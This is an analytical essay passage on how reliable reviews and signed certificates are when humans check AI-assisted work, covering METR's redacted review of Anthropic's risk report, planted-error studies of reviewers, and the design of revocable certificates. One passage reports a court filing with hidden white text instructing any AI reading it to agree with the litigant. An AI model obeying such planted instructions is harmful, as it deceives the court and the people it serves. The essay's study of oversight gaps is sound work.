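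In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey whose sample size and framing made it weak evidence. METR tied separate reviews to two versions of the report and promised another update if later edits mattered. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covered edits that Anthropic was expected to make. This keeps the review from being out of date when the report is revised, but readers still have to check that Anthropic made those edits.

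### Relying on a review with the evidence removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether a finding depended on the missing material. METR was also free to share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. A table in the assessment describes the missing material in general terms, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

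Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said the redacted details were also commercially sensitive. Both reasons are plausible, but a reader can't tell which redactions kept dangerous information from spreading and which only protected Anthropic's lead over its competitors.

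*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important forecast in METR's assessment, but Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis, so readers can't judge whether METR overlooked a bottleneck.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be so, but METR also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's estimate of about two, with 1.3 or 3 also possible, already takes the hidden evidence into account, so raising the estimate because of the redactions would count that evidence twice.

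A review can have value even when its evidence is secret. Investors never see Pell & Moss's file either, but PCAOB inspectors can check the work in it against published standards and penalise the firm if the work falls short. No regulator routinely inspects METR's evidence. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would at least let someone else see the material. A second evaluator with the same access could also help, much as a second proof checker does.

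If METR published a digest of the unredacted assessment now, anyone who received the full text in five years could confirm that it was the original. But the digest wouldn't help today's reader judge the evidence.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also narrowed the work midway through, dropping a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR hadn't yet reached a conclusion on this, and it disclosed the change. The acceleration estimate doesn't depend on the missing check, but readers didn't learn how much computing power Anthropic uses for safety. When a client significantly restricts a financial audit, the auditor ordinarily has to decline to give an opinion on the accounts.

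METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. Financial auditors face a similar pressure because their clients can replace them. But a listed US company must have an audit every year and must disclose a change of auditor, along with certain disagreements with the old one.

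The terms had been worse for an earlier review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic requested no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Unlike a redaction, a veto leaves no visible gap, so someone who sees only the published reviews can't tell whether there were unfavourable ones, just as a reader of Adler's favourable certificate can't tell whether she also signed an unfavourable one. The reviewers expected different terms in future.

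### The White House Accord's auditors

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic says one of them is to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. They also agreed to form internal safety teams.

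As of early December, no published standard appears to specify what these auditors will attest. An auditor might report that a company followed its own safety policy, which would be easy for a company with a weak policy. Or it might report that the company's controls would stop a dangerous model from being released, which is much harder to support. METR's November assessment instead estimated a rate of progress. It's unclear whether using an unpaid evaluator such as METR would satisfy a commitment to "hire" an auditor.

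Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring. These standards could give the auditors something to check against, as accounting rules do for Pell & Moss. But the auditors would also need rules like the PCAOB's on how much to test, what records to keep and what wording to sign.

There also appears to be no published rule on whether these auditors may revise a report or must warn anyone who relied on it. Suppose an auditor signs a report in February stating that a company's monitoring of its AI systems works, then learns in May that the company had concealed a serious failure in January. Unless the coming standards cover this, the auditor's freedom to tell the public may depend on its contract with the company.

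## How many errors human reviewers find

A company could test its auditors by hiding a known failure in the evidence and seeing whether they report it. A medical journal tested its reviewers this way two decades ago, and researchers have since run similar experiments on doctors and programmers who check AI output. The results give a rough idea of how often a competent person approves work with a serious mistake.

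### Planted errors at a medical journal

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed a trial with 607 peer reviewers for the BMJ, a British medical journal. The team inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three papers, and sent all three to every reviewer over the course of the study. Between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*.

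Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%. Individual results varied a lot. The standard deviation for the first paper was 1.9, so a reviewer one standard deviation above the average found four or five errors, and one equally far below found at most one. Haste is unlikely to explain the missed errors, since reviewers spent almost two hours on a paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*.

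These counts may understate what the reviewers noticed. In a letter to Times Higher Education, one reviewer described a similar BMJ test with eight planted errors. The reviewer had listed three fatal flaws, told the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look more closely. The verdict was right, but an error count would have recorded at least five misses.

Verdicts in the larger trial were also better than the error counts suggest. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), 76% of untrained reviewers recommended rejection, even though they had found an average of only 2.13 major errors. One serious error is enough to reject a paper, and a reviewer with an independent 29% chance of spotting each of nine errors would miss all nine only about 5% of the time (0.71⁹). A computer program with one subtle bug is closer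 to a paper with a single error, which the same reviewer would miss 71% of the time.

Reviewers who didn't reject the papers had found fewer errors than those who did. The error that reviewers caught most often was biased randomisation, meaning that the method of assigning patients to treatments could have made the groups unequal from the start. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had identified this error, compared with under 40% of those who didn't.

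One group of reviewers attended a workshop and another worked through a self-taught package. Afterwards the two groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. The benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of ten trials, found only low-certainty evidence that training improves error detection. Its estimate, based on one study, was that reviewers find 3.25 out of nine errors with training and 2.7 without.

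### Doctors and programmers checking AI output

PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 test in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, so only about a quarter to a third caught and fixed a typical one.

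The doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits. Since they left errors in more drafts than that, some of them must have edited a draft and still missed the mistake. An edit history showing changes would therefore be weak evidence that the doctor checked the facts. Three-quarters of the participants considered the drafts safe.

That study was small, with twenty doctors and four errors, and review sometimes works much better. For example, *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognised clinical notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

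Whether people catch errors in AI-written code depends heavily on whether something visibly fails. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that failed the automatic checks, and sometimes code with a defect that the checks missed. Participants readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed, but when the checks passed, they often missed the defect while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have exposed the problem, and others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

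The silent defects matter more for review certificates, because a team will usually fix a failed test before anyone signs. The experiment also casts doubt on certificates in which reviewers rate their own thoroughness, such as Crev's, because a participant who had missed the defect might honestly have entered "high".

AI advice can change where reviewers look without helping them find more problems. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems, ranging from poor documentation to bugs, in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. Some reviewers started from scratch, some from a ChatGPT review, and some from a review that listed every planted problem and was presented to them as AI-generated.

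| Starting point | Planted problems found (median) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 50% | 42 minutes |
| ChatGPT's review | 50% | 56 minutes |
| Complete review | 100% | 57 minutes |

ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the planted problems on average, so the developers who received them added little. They concentrated on the lines ChatGPT had mentioned, while developers who started without a review commented on a wider range of lines. Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers read the code themselves before consulting the AI. Today's models would probably write better reviews than the GPT-4 model in this study, but a reviewer who checks only the lines the AI mentions will still miss any problems elsewhere in the code.

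Warnings may not be enough to keep people from relying too much on AI. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which a rigged version of ChatGPT recommended MD5, an outdated hash function, to 76 participants. They relied on the chatbot too much even when the researchers added warnings.

The evidence on time and volume is weaker because it comes mainly from surveys. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 55% of about 200 developers said large or multi-file AI changes were hard to review, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in plausible-looking code. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Developers described bigger and more frequent changes, pressure to work faster, and code authors who took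 less care with their own submissions, all of which could lead to shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI to help them review found it no easier to keep up.

Only 9% of the people Newman and colleagues contacted gave usable responses, and nobody counted the bugs that respondents missed. A controlled experiment on fatigue could give reviewers the same faulty changes early and late in a long queue and compare how many they caught.

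### What an approval is worth

A catch rate doesn't by itself tell a reader how likely an approved item is to be defective. That also depends on how many submissions were defective to begin with and how often reviewers reject sound ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the three. Let d be the share of submissions with a serious defect, c the share of those that reviewers catch, and f the share of sound submissions that they wrongly reject:

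P(defective | approved) = d(1 − c) / [d(1 − c) + (1 − d)(1 − f)]

Suppose the online shop receives 1,000 changes to its software, 20% of which contain a serious defect, and reviewers catch 60% of the defective changes and wrongly reject 5% of the sound ones. They then approve 80 of the 200 defective changes and 760 of the 800 sound ones, so about 9.5% of the 840 approved changes are defective.

If reviewers catch only 30% of defective changes, they approve 140 of them along with the same 760 sound ones, so about 15.6% of approved changes are defective. Without review, 20% would be defective. A 30% catch rate isn't an especially pessimistic assumption, because it is close to the rates at which the BMJ's reviewers caught individual errors and Biro's doctors caught faulty drafts.

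A reviewer's approval is less reliable when more of the submissions are defective. If a reviewer catches 60% of defective changes, about 2.2% of approved changes would be defective when 5% of submissions are, and about 22% when 40% are. Ruth Adler's certificate doesn't include the defect rate of the submissions she reviews. If her workplace switches to a less reliable AI system, her approvals become less trustworthy even though she reviews as carefully as before.

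A higher volume of changes makes this worse if it also makes reviewers less careful. Suppose AI tools double the number of changes to 2,000, still with 20% defective, and hurried reviewers catch 30% of the defective changes instead of 60%. The number of defective changes they approve more than triples, from 80 to 280. No experiment has established that doubling the load halves the catch rate, so this example only illustrates how the two effects multiply.

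With a formal certificate, a sound checker rejects every program that violates the specification, so c is 1 for those defects and the formula gives zero. The remaining risk comes from defects that the specification doesn't cover and from faults in the trusted base. The checker's perfect record on specification violations is not evidence of how common these other problems are.

Karl Hopkins, who works in the British public sector, argues in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* that any organization listing "human review" as a safeguard should have evidence that its reviewers can catch realistic failures under normal working conditions. Any errors planted to test this should resemble those the AI system makes, because a test full of obvious mistakes would make reviewers look better than they are.

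### Why a second reviewer may add little

Requiring two approvals may reduce the number of defects that get through. If each reviewer catches 60% of defects and their misses are unrelated, the first misses 80 of the shop's 200 defective changes, and the second catches 48 of those, leaving 32.

Reviewers' misses are usually correlated, because some defects are harder to see than others. Suppose 100 of 200 defects are obvious and 100 are subtle, and each reviewer catches 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones, or 60% overall. The first reviewer misses 80 defects, 10 obvious and 70 subtle. Even if the two reviewers never speak to each other, the second catches only 30 of those 80, because most of them are subtle.

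The table assumes that both reviewers must approve a change and that they make their wrong rejections independently.

| Second reviewer | Defective changes approved | Sound changes approved | Share of approvals that are defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 760 | 9.5% |
| Misses unrelated to the first reviewer's | 32 | 722 | 4.2% |
| Misses mostly the same subtle defects | 50 | 722 | 6.5% |
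| Misses exactly the same defects | 80 | 722 | 10.0% |

In the last row, the second reviewer makes the approvals slightly less reliable. The second reviewer catches no additional defects but wrongly rejects 38 more sound changes, so the same 80 defects remain among fewer approved changes.

Shared AI advice could push a team toward that last row. If two programmers start from the same AI review and look mainly at the lines it mentions, as the developers in the 2024 experiment tended to, their approvals partly repeat the AI's. AI reviewers can also repeat one another. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports a small test on Python functions with one planted bug each. On a function that interpolated rates, all five AI reviews flagged an assumption that the data was sorted, missed the faulty interpolation method, and declared the code correct, so it would have been misleading to count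 them as five independent approvals.

It isn't known how common such shared misses are. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) notes that AI authors and reviewers may fail in the same ways if they use related models, but that public data can't show whether they do, because it doesn't record which models were used or which defects the code had. It suggests planting known defects and comparing reviewers that use the same model as the author, a related model or an independent one.

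A second reviewer is more useful when working from different evidence from the first. Hopkins describes a court case, Arbuckle v Tanner, in which AI-generated transcripts appeared to carry a real transcriber's signature. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript and found 39 discrepancies. Another careful reading of the false transcript would probably have exposed few of them. A second reviewer of Adler's refund program could test it on past purchases instead of rereading the 42 lines.

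### Questions that reviewers answer consistently

Reviewers may also disagree because the question on the certificate has no stable answer. In *Evidence Records for Public-Record Changes*, Brandes (2026) compared two kinds of question about ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers record their plans for medical trials. A trial's primary endpoint is the main result it is designed to measure. If researchers change the endpoint after collecting the data, readers may suspect that they picked whichever result looked best.

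A rule can answer some questions about such changes, such as whether the endpoint field changed after the trial's recorded completion date. Brandes wrote software to apply five such rules to 4,485 updates from 100 trials related to breast cancer. Each resulting record contains the rules the change satisfies, the registry's description of the change, and digests of the sources. A reader can check 80 of the 109 answers from the published records alone and the rest with the relevant registry data.

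The rules needed careful wording. A simple test for late endpoint changes flagged 73 updates, but 63 of them coincided with the posting of results, when researchers often edit these fields anyway. A stricter rule excluded those 63 and left 10. Brandes doesn't claim that the excluded updates were harmless.

The other question was whether a change was "critical". Brandes's software had given 30 changes that label, and four reviewers judged them from the raw material without seeing the label. Brandes had decided in advance that a reviewer would have to confirm at least 24 of the 30. The four confirmed 4, 5, 12 and 17. The reviewers who confirmed the most and the fewest must therefore have disagreed about at least 13 changes, although they used the same written criteria. Brandes now publishes the label only with a warning that nobody has validated it.

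The failure could partly reflect poor criteria or a poor classifier, and Brandes doesn't give the reviewers' qualifications. But code reviewers seem to have a similar problem with broad judgments. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to rate four pieces of code, randomly labelling the author as junior or senior. Engineers rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when the author was labelled junior. A label indicating that the author had used AI made no detectable difference. Three of the four pieces contained planted bugs, and some engineers left no comments on them, so partway through the study the researchers required at least one comment.

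In another experiment, the supposed source of the code did matter. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two fixes for each of four security flaws. AI models had written all the fixes, but after each choice the researchers falsely said that a person had written one of the two. Participants showed some tendency to switch to the supposedly human fix, though most ignored the information. The Microsoft engineers' greater familiarity with AI may explain the difference between the two results. In both experiments, some reviewers changed their opinions even though the code stayed the same.

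Expert judgment can be consistent when the question is narrow. *The Missing Complement* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether AI coding agents find the parts of a program they need for their next step. Two outside experts checked 80 of the answer keys, item by item, and both accepted 77. They agreed completely on 151 of 155 groups of items. Agreement was easier here than in Brandes's test, where reviewers had to work from raw material, because other experts had already reviewed and corrected the keys and most deserved to be accepted.

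Consistent answers can still be wrong. In early versions of Brandes's records, the software reported 13 cases in which researchers had removed their explanation for stopping a trial. In nine, the explanation hadn't changed. The software had treated a missing file as an empty field, and would have made the same mistake on every run. Brandes found the error by comparing the answers with the registry's description of each change, and published corrected records without altering the old ones. A later check found three changes that another rule had missed. No comparable check can show that "critical" was the wrong label.

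A reviewer can therefore contribute more to a certificate by answering narrower questions, such as "Does the program refund any purchase older than 30 days?" A second reviewer can check the answer, and a single counterexample can refute it. "Is this change ready?" also involves design, risk and taste, on which competent colleagues may differ. Adler must still answer that broader question before the shop can release the program, but the certificate should present her answer as a decision, separate from the facts she checked.

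### What review does besides finding errors

Defenders of review can accept these figures and still argue that catching defects is only part of its purpose. Reviewers also suggest improvements, learn how the work is done, discourage careless submissions and give others someone to hold responsible, though the evidence for these benefits is uneven.

There is some direct evidence that review improves papers. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* describes an earlier study of medical trial reports in which journal reviewers missed more omissions than they detected and asked for few changes. The researchers still judged that most of the requested changes improved the papers, for example by toning down conclusions that the results didn't support. A review can therefore be worth doing even if the final approval is weak evidence that no errors remain.

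Sharing knowledge is a recognised aim of code review, but AI may be making review less effective at it. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 50% of developers who had worked before AI-assisted coding agreed that review had become less valuable for learning new coding approaches, while 28% disagreed. The survey measured opinions about one kind of learning, not what the developers knew. Reviewers may still learn what a colleague's program does, which helps when that colleague is away.

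Expecting a review could make authors more careful, and this deterrent effect could matter a great deal. If it cut the share of defective submissions from 20% to 10%, reviewers who caught only 30% of defects would leave about 7.6% of approvals defective, compared with 9.5% for reviewers who caught 60% but deterred nobody. There appears to be no experiment that measures this effect for AI-assisted work. Expecting a review could also make authors less careful, because an author who knows that a colleague will check the code may submit it without reading it. The survey's complaints about careless authors are consistent with that. A team could measure the effect by telling authors, for a random half of their changes, that nobody will review them, and counting the defects in both halves before any review.

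The case for having someone answer for the result rests more on rules than on experiments. A licensing board can discipline an engineer who carelessly seals a plan, and kernel developers can write to the person named in a Reviewed-by tag. These arrangements work even if the reviewer misses most errors. Newman and colleagues also cite a finding by Alami and colleagues that AI review tools weaken a team's shared sense of accountability, partly because reviewers and authors deal with each other less. But a name on the certificate guarantees only that there is someone to ask. If Adler skimmed the 42 lines, her employer can still hold her responsible for the bad refunds, but she won't be able to explain why the program made them.

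## Whether a signed certificate should be permanent

If the online shop's reviewers catch 60% of the defective changes among 1,000 submissions, they still approve 80 defective ones. When some of these are discovered, the shop will have to decide whether to correct their certificates, delete them, or leave them exactly as the reviewers signed them.

### The case for permanence

People have most reason to edit a certificate once something has gone wrong. After a run of bad refunds, Ruth Adler might wish she had written "probably" instead of "yes". Her manager might want her note about currency conversion removed, because it suggests that the shop released the program knowing about a gap. If nobody can change the text, Adler can prove she gave the warning, and the shop can prove she approved the program. A colleague who released the program because of her approval can also show what she wrote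 at the time.

Permanent certificates also preserve evidence about how good the reviewers are. The shop's reviewers approved 840 changes, including the 80 defective ones. If they could delete each approval that turned out to be wrong, the record might eventually show 760 approvals and no mistakes.

A fixed certificate also can't come to cover work the reviewer didn't approve. Hopkins describes a Florida case, JMOR Properties v Artist Alley Townhomes, in which a lawyer told the court that he had removed invented legal authorities from an AI-generated draft and prepared a corrected version, but the uncorrected draft reached the court. An approval containing the corrected draft's digest wouldn't have matched the uncorrected one, and a comparison before filing would have exposed the mix-up. The approval must stay tied to one version for this to work, but it doesn't have to stay in force forever.

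### The case against it

A certificate for a defective change is wrong from the moment the reviewer signs it, and a permanent copy can mislead people for years. Others become outdated, for example when the shop shortens its return period. In both cases, a later reader finds a name, a verdict and a valid signature, and may assume the certificate is current.

Reviewers can also sign text they never saw. In another case that Hopkins describes, Elliott v New York Bariatric Group, a litigant hid tiny white text on a white background in court filings, mostly to instruct any AI system reading them to agree with him. A digest of such a file covers the hidden text too, so the signature of a reviewer who signed it would permanently cover instructions they hadn't read.

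Stolen keys are a harder problem. Suppose a thief copies Adler's private key on 5 April and signs ten approvals in her name. Adler has to be able to disown them, but if she can disown anything signed with that key, she can also escape a genuine approval by claiming that the theft happened before she signed it. Trusted timestamps help, because an approval timestamped in March can't have been signed by someone who got the key in April. But readers still have to rely on someone's account of when the theft happened.

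Some certificates contain personal data, such as a patient's name. EU law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased, which is awkward if the certificate is in an append-only log. Logging only a digest may not be enough. Anyone who guesses the wording of a short certificate can compute its digest and look for a match. A common remedy is to add a long random number r before computing the digest:

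log entry = H(r ‖ certificate)

If the hospital later erases both r and the certificate, the entry stays in the log and the log's proofs still work, but nobody can feasibly test a guess against it. Whether this counts as erasure is a legal question, and the method fails if somebody else has kept a copy. Kornai acknowledges that ClawXiv can't guarantee deletion once copies of a paper are widespread. Storage can also lapse. By default, ClawXiv's scripts pay one of its storage networks for only two years, after which someone has to renew.

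### A fixed text with a changeable status

A compromise is to fix the certificate's text and keep its status in a separate record. The status might be "current", "superseded", "disputed" or "revoked". Changing it means adding a signed entry:

status entry = digest of certificate ‖ new status ‖ reason ‖ time ‖ digest of previous entry

The chain of digests exposes changes to earlier entries, as in Git's history. Someone could still hide the newest entry, so readers need a source they trust for the latest status.

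Linked addenda give the details of corrections to a signed certificate. Doctors already correct clinical notes this way. Similarly, auditors add dated papers to closed files, and New York engineers write "altered by" on revised plans. The withdrawn objection to Chapter 6 of OpenAI's proofs also remains on record with an explanation.

The heading of an addendum should make clear whether the verdict has changed. The State Bar of California's *Panel 2 Written Materials* reproduces a March 2026 order in which an appeal court modified an opinion it had already filed. The line "No change in judgment" appears under the title, so readers know immediately that the outcome stands. Without such a line, an addendum correcting Adler's job title would look much like one about a bug she had missed.

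### One defect under three designs

Suppose Adler signs a certificate for the refund program on 1 March. On 3 March a colleague rewords the email sent with refunds. On 10 April an accountant discovers that the program has refunded some purchases after 45 days, because for customers who pay in instalments it counts the refund period from the last payment instead of the purchase. The bug was already in the version Adler approved.

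The table shows what someone who looks up the certificate on 11 April would find.

| Design | Adler's verdict | The 3 March edit | The 10 April defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freely editable | Whatever the last editor left, such as "Yes, except for instalment purchases", still dated 1 March | Hidden, if someone has pasted in the new file's digest | Looks like a limitation that Adler disclosed from the start |
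| Locked, with no status | "Yes; approved", with a valid signature | The digest comparison fails | No sign of it |
| Fixed text with a status | "Yes; approved", marked "revoked on 10 April" | The comparison fails, and the status record explains that the approval covers only the 1 March version | An addendum describes the bug and confirms that it was in the version she approved |

The editable certificate shifts the blame to whoever released the program despite the supposed warning. The locked one accurately records what Adler wrote, but it could lead to a bad repair. A programmer who hears about the refunds and sees the failed comparison may blame the 3 March edit and restore the 1 March version. Every check would then pass, but the bug would remain.

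From the status and addendum, the programmer knows that restoring the old version won't help. If Adler approves a repaired version on 14 April, the new certificate should refer to the old one, which should stay marked "revoked". Changing its status to "superseded" would suggest that it had merely become outdated.

The status changes only after someone finds the problem, so the third design would have shown a defective program as currently approved for the 40 days from 1 March to 10 April.

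### ClawXiv's layered signatures

In ClawXiv's partly built system of layers, each editor signs only for their own changes, not the whole document. Layer 0 is the AI system's draft. It is stored with the model's name, the time and a conversation identifier, and nobody may change it afterwards.

Suppose an AI system drafts a report on the shop's refunds. Adler corrects a figure in layer 1, and a colleague rewrites the summary in layer 2. Their manager, Omar Lund, then releases the report and signs the whole stack. Kornai defines this final signature as approval of the current document and a statement that the layers accurately record its history. Lund doesn't claim to have written any of the report.

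If the new summary turns out to be wrong, the colleague's signature and Lund's approval are in question, but Adler's correction isn't. If the mistake was in the AI system's draft and nobody changed it, Lund is the only person who approved it. Most of the responsibility therefore rests with Lund as the final signer, who could sign without reading the report carefully.

Lund's statement about the history is also hard to verify. The colleague could have asked another AI system to write the new summary and pasted it in as their own edit. The layers would then list the colleague as its author, and every signature would be valid. Kornai recognises a similar problem with light paraphrasing. A list of changes records the paraphrase but doesn't show whose idea the passage was, so Kornai suggests explaining this in an accompanying note.

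### When documents change during the review

Work can also change while the reviewer is still reading it. In *The Last Human Gate*, Canale (2026) considers how far software could take over the reviews companies require before they buy or release a system. Canale argues that a review's rules must specify in advance what happens if documents change partway through. The reviewer could freeze one version of the evidence, refresh the affected checks, or reopen the review.

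Suppose Adler starts reading at 9:00, a colleague uploads a new version at 11:00, and she had planned to sign at noon.

| Rule | What Adler does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Finishes the 9:00 version and signs its digest | The certificate doesn't cover the latest program |
| Refresh | Reads the 11:00 changes and repeats the checks they affect | She may misjudge what they affect |
| Reopen | Starts again with the 11:00 version | If a review takes three hours and changes arrive every two, she never finishes |

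Canale doesn't choose between freezing and refreshing. Freezing seems the best default for a permanent certificate, because the text will always describe a version that a reader can identify. Adler can then review later changes and issue a second certificate that supersedes the first. Refreshing is quicker, but a small edit in one file can change how the program behaves elsewhere, as when a colleague redefined "days" as working days.

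The evidence can change even if the program doesn't. If Adler compared the program with a return policy on the shop's website, and someone edited the policy at 11:00, the program's digest would still match. Her certificate should also include the policy's digest. Canale similarly wants each decision record to identify the policy, the state of the sources and the reviewer's authority. The shop could later change its policy and reach a different decision about the same program without contradicting the earlier one.

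Canale also tested AI models on reviews of 300 synthetic projects, but those reviews used fixed inputs, so the results don't show which of the three rules works best.

### Who may revoke a certificate

Adler should be able to revoke her own approval, but she may have left the shop, lost her key or refused to admit the mistake, so the shop needs someone else who can revoke it. If that person is her manager, he could revoke an unfavourable review just before an audit, which would be another way of softening her judgment.

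The shop could let Adler revoke her certificate, a named safety officer suspend it during an investigation, and anyone affected attach a dispute without changing its status. Each entry would show who made it and why, and Adler's words would remain readable. If the manager complained about a rejection and the safety officer suspended it the next day, an auditor would see both entries and know to ask whether the complaint led to the suspension.

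*AI to Learn 2.0* (Shintani, 2026) proposes related requirements for work that people produce with AI. A named person or team must be able to correct or withdraw the result, and the record must specify what would trigger a withdrawal. Shintani separately scores the description of where a result applies and the plan for handling failures, then keeps the lower score, so a precise description can't make up for having no plan. Shintani leaves open whether the passing score is set at the right level.

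Adler's certificate could include the trigger "suspend if the program refunds any purchase older than 30 days". The accountant's discovery on 10 April would suspend the certificate at once, before anyone had worked out who was at fault.

Revocation needs its own protection against stolen keys. If Adler's signing key were enough to revoke a certificate, a thief could cancel her genuine approvals as well as forge new ones. Requiring a separate revocation key, or confirmation by a second person, would make it harder to cancel them. For AI co-authors, ClawXiv's software creates a new key for each document and discards the private half after signing. This prevents anyone from stealing the key later, but it also prevents its use for signing a revocation, so someone else has to issue any withdrawal.

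### Copies that miss the revocation

If someone printed Adler's certificate on 9 April or saved it on an offline computer, that copy would not show that she revoked it the next day.

The shop can limit the damage by giving each status an expiry time. Its server could sign a statement such as "current at 09:00 on 9 April; check again by 09:00 on 10 April" and include it in every copy. A reader who checked on time could then rely on a revoked certificate for at most a day. A 90-day limit would raise that to about three months, but readers would need to check far less often.

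The shop must also decide what readers should do when the server is unavailable. If they reject every certificate, a brief fault could stop all releases. If they accept the last known status, someone could hide a revocation by blocking the connection. Rejecting is safer where a mistake could injure someone, but a shop that can reverse a bad refund might reasonably accept the last known status.

Formal certificates depend less on a status service, because a reader can repeat the check offline. But the reader still needs to know about a newly discovered bug in the checker or a change in the shop's policy.

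### Whether permanence would make reviewers more cautious

A reviewer whose mistakes will stay on record may refuse to sign doubtful work, which isn't necessarily bad. Suppose, using invented rates, that permanence led the shop's reviewers to catch 75% of defective changes instead of 60%, but also to reject 20% of sound ones instead of 5%. Defective approvals would fall from 80 to 50, and from about 9.5% of all approvals to 7.2%, but reviewers would send back 120 more sound changes. The shop might accept that for a payment system but not for the wording of its emails. Permanence could also drive away the most conscientious reviewers, leaving people who worry less about being wrong.

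Hedging is more clearly harmful when it makes the certificate uninformative, as in "Appears satisfactory on the information provided," which would remain true after almost any failure. A specific caveat such as "Did not check currency conversion" is useful because the next reviewer knows where to look. Narrow questions discourage vague hedging, especially if the shop accepts "not checked" as an answer.

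Signing should be less daunting if a certificate's status can change, since a reviewer who discovers a mistake can add a correction beside the original. This works only if the employer doesn't punish reviewers for changing the status. If Adler's bonus depended on having few revocations, she would have a reason to keep quiet about a bug that nobody else had noticed. Limiting how long certificates are kept and who can read them could also help. Auditors, for example, keep their closed files for seven years and don't publish them.

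A company could test these effects by telling half its reviewers that their certificates were permanent and the other half that they could edit them. It could then give both groups the same changes with planted defects and compare how many defects each group caught, how much sound work each group rejected and how often each group wrote "not checked".

### A false certificate in Arbuckle v Tanner

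In 2026, a man appealing a parenting and child support order in Nova Scotia filed court transcripts with a certification that the named transcriber had never given. *Nova Scotia court tosses out self-represented litigant’s appeal after he blames AI* (Mach, 2026) is the fullest press account.

The appellant, Kevin Arbuckle, represented himself. The court's rules required him to file a transcript of the trial and a certificate confirming that he had ordered it from a certified court reporter. He filed a certificate naming a transcription company. The other side's lawyer, Lynn Connors, found that his first transcript was incomplete, and the court let him file another. She compared the second one with a transcript she had ordered independently and found 39 discrepancies. She contacted the transcriber named on both of his versions, who said she had not prepared or certified either one.

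Arbuckle admitted in late July that he had used AI tools. He told the court that the AI had copied the certification from a genuine transcript on his computer without his knowledge. Justice Robin Gogan dismissed the appeal on 12 August. In a passage of the judgment quoted by LIANS, the Nova Scotia lawyers' insurance association, she found that Arbuckle knew he hadn't complied with the rules, and called his reasons for carrying on "immaterial". She described his conduct as "non-compliance well disguised as compliance".

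If the court had sealed each transcript on arrival with a digest and a trusted timestamp, both transcripts would have passed every later check. The seal would have shown that nobody had altered the file since Arbuckle submitted it, but it would also have preserved the copied signature.

A digital signature from the transcriber would have been more useful. If she had signed a digest of her genuine transcript, the signature would have failed when copied to a different one. But unless the court required a signature, nobody would have noticed that it was missing. The transcriber's signature also wouldn't have helped with Arbuckle's own certificate about ordering the transcript. He could have signed that with his own key, and the signature would have been valid even though, according to LIANS, he later admitted that he hadn't used the court transcriber.

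A valid signature wouldn't have exposed the errors in an Indiana case either. 404 Media's *A Court Reporter Submitted AI-Generated Errors in Official Court Transcript, Judge Says* reports a decision of 23 July 2026 in which Judge Paul Felix criticised a transcript from a real court reporter. In the footnote that Language Log quotes, the judge lists passages credited to the wrong speaker, including a prosecution closing argument attributed to the court. He thought that generative AI might have helped to prepare the transcript.

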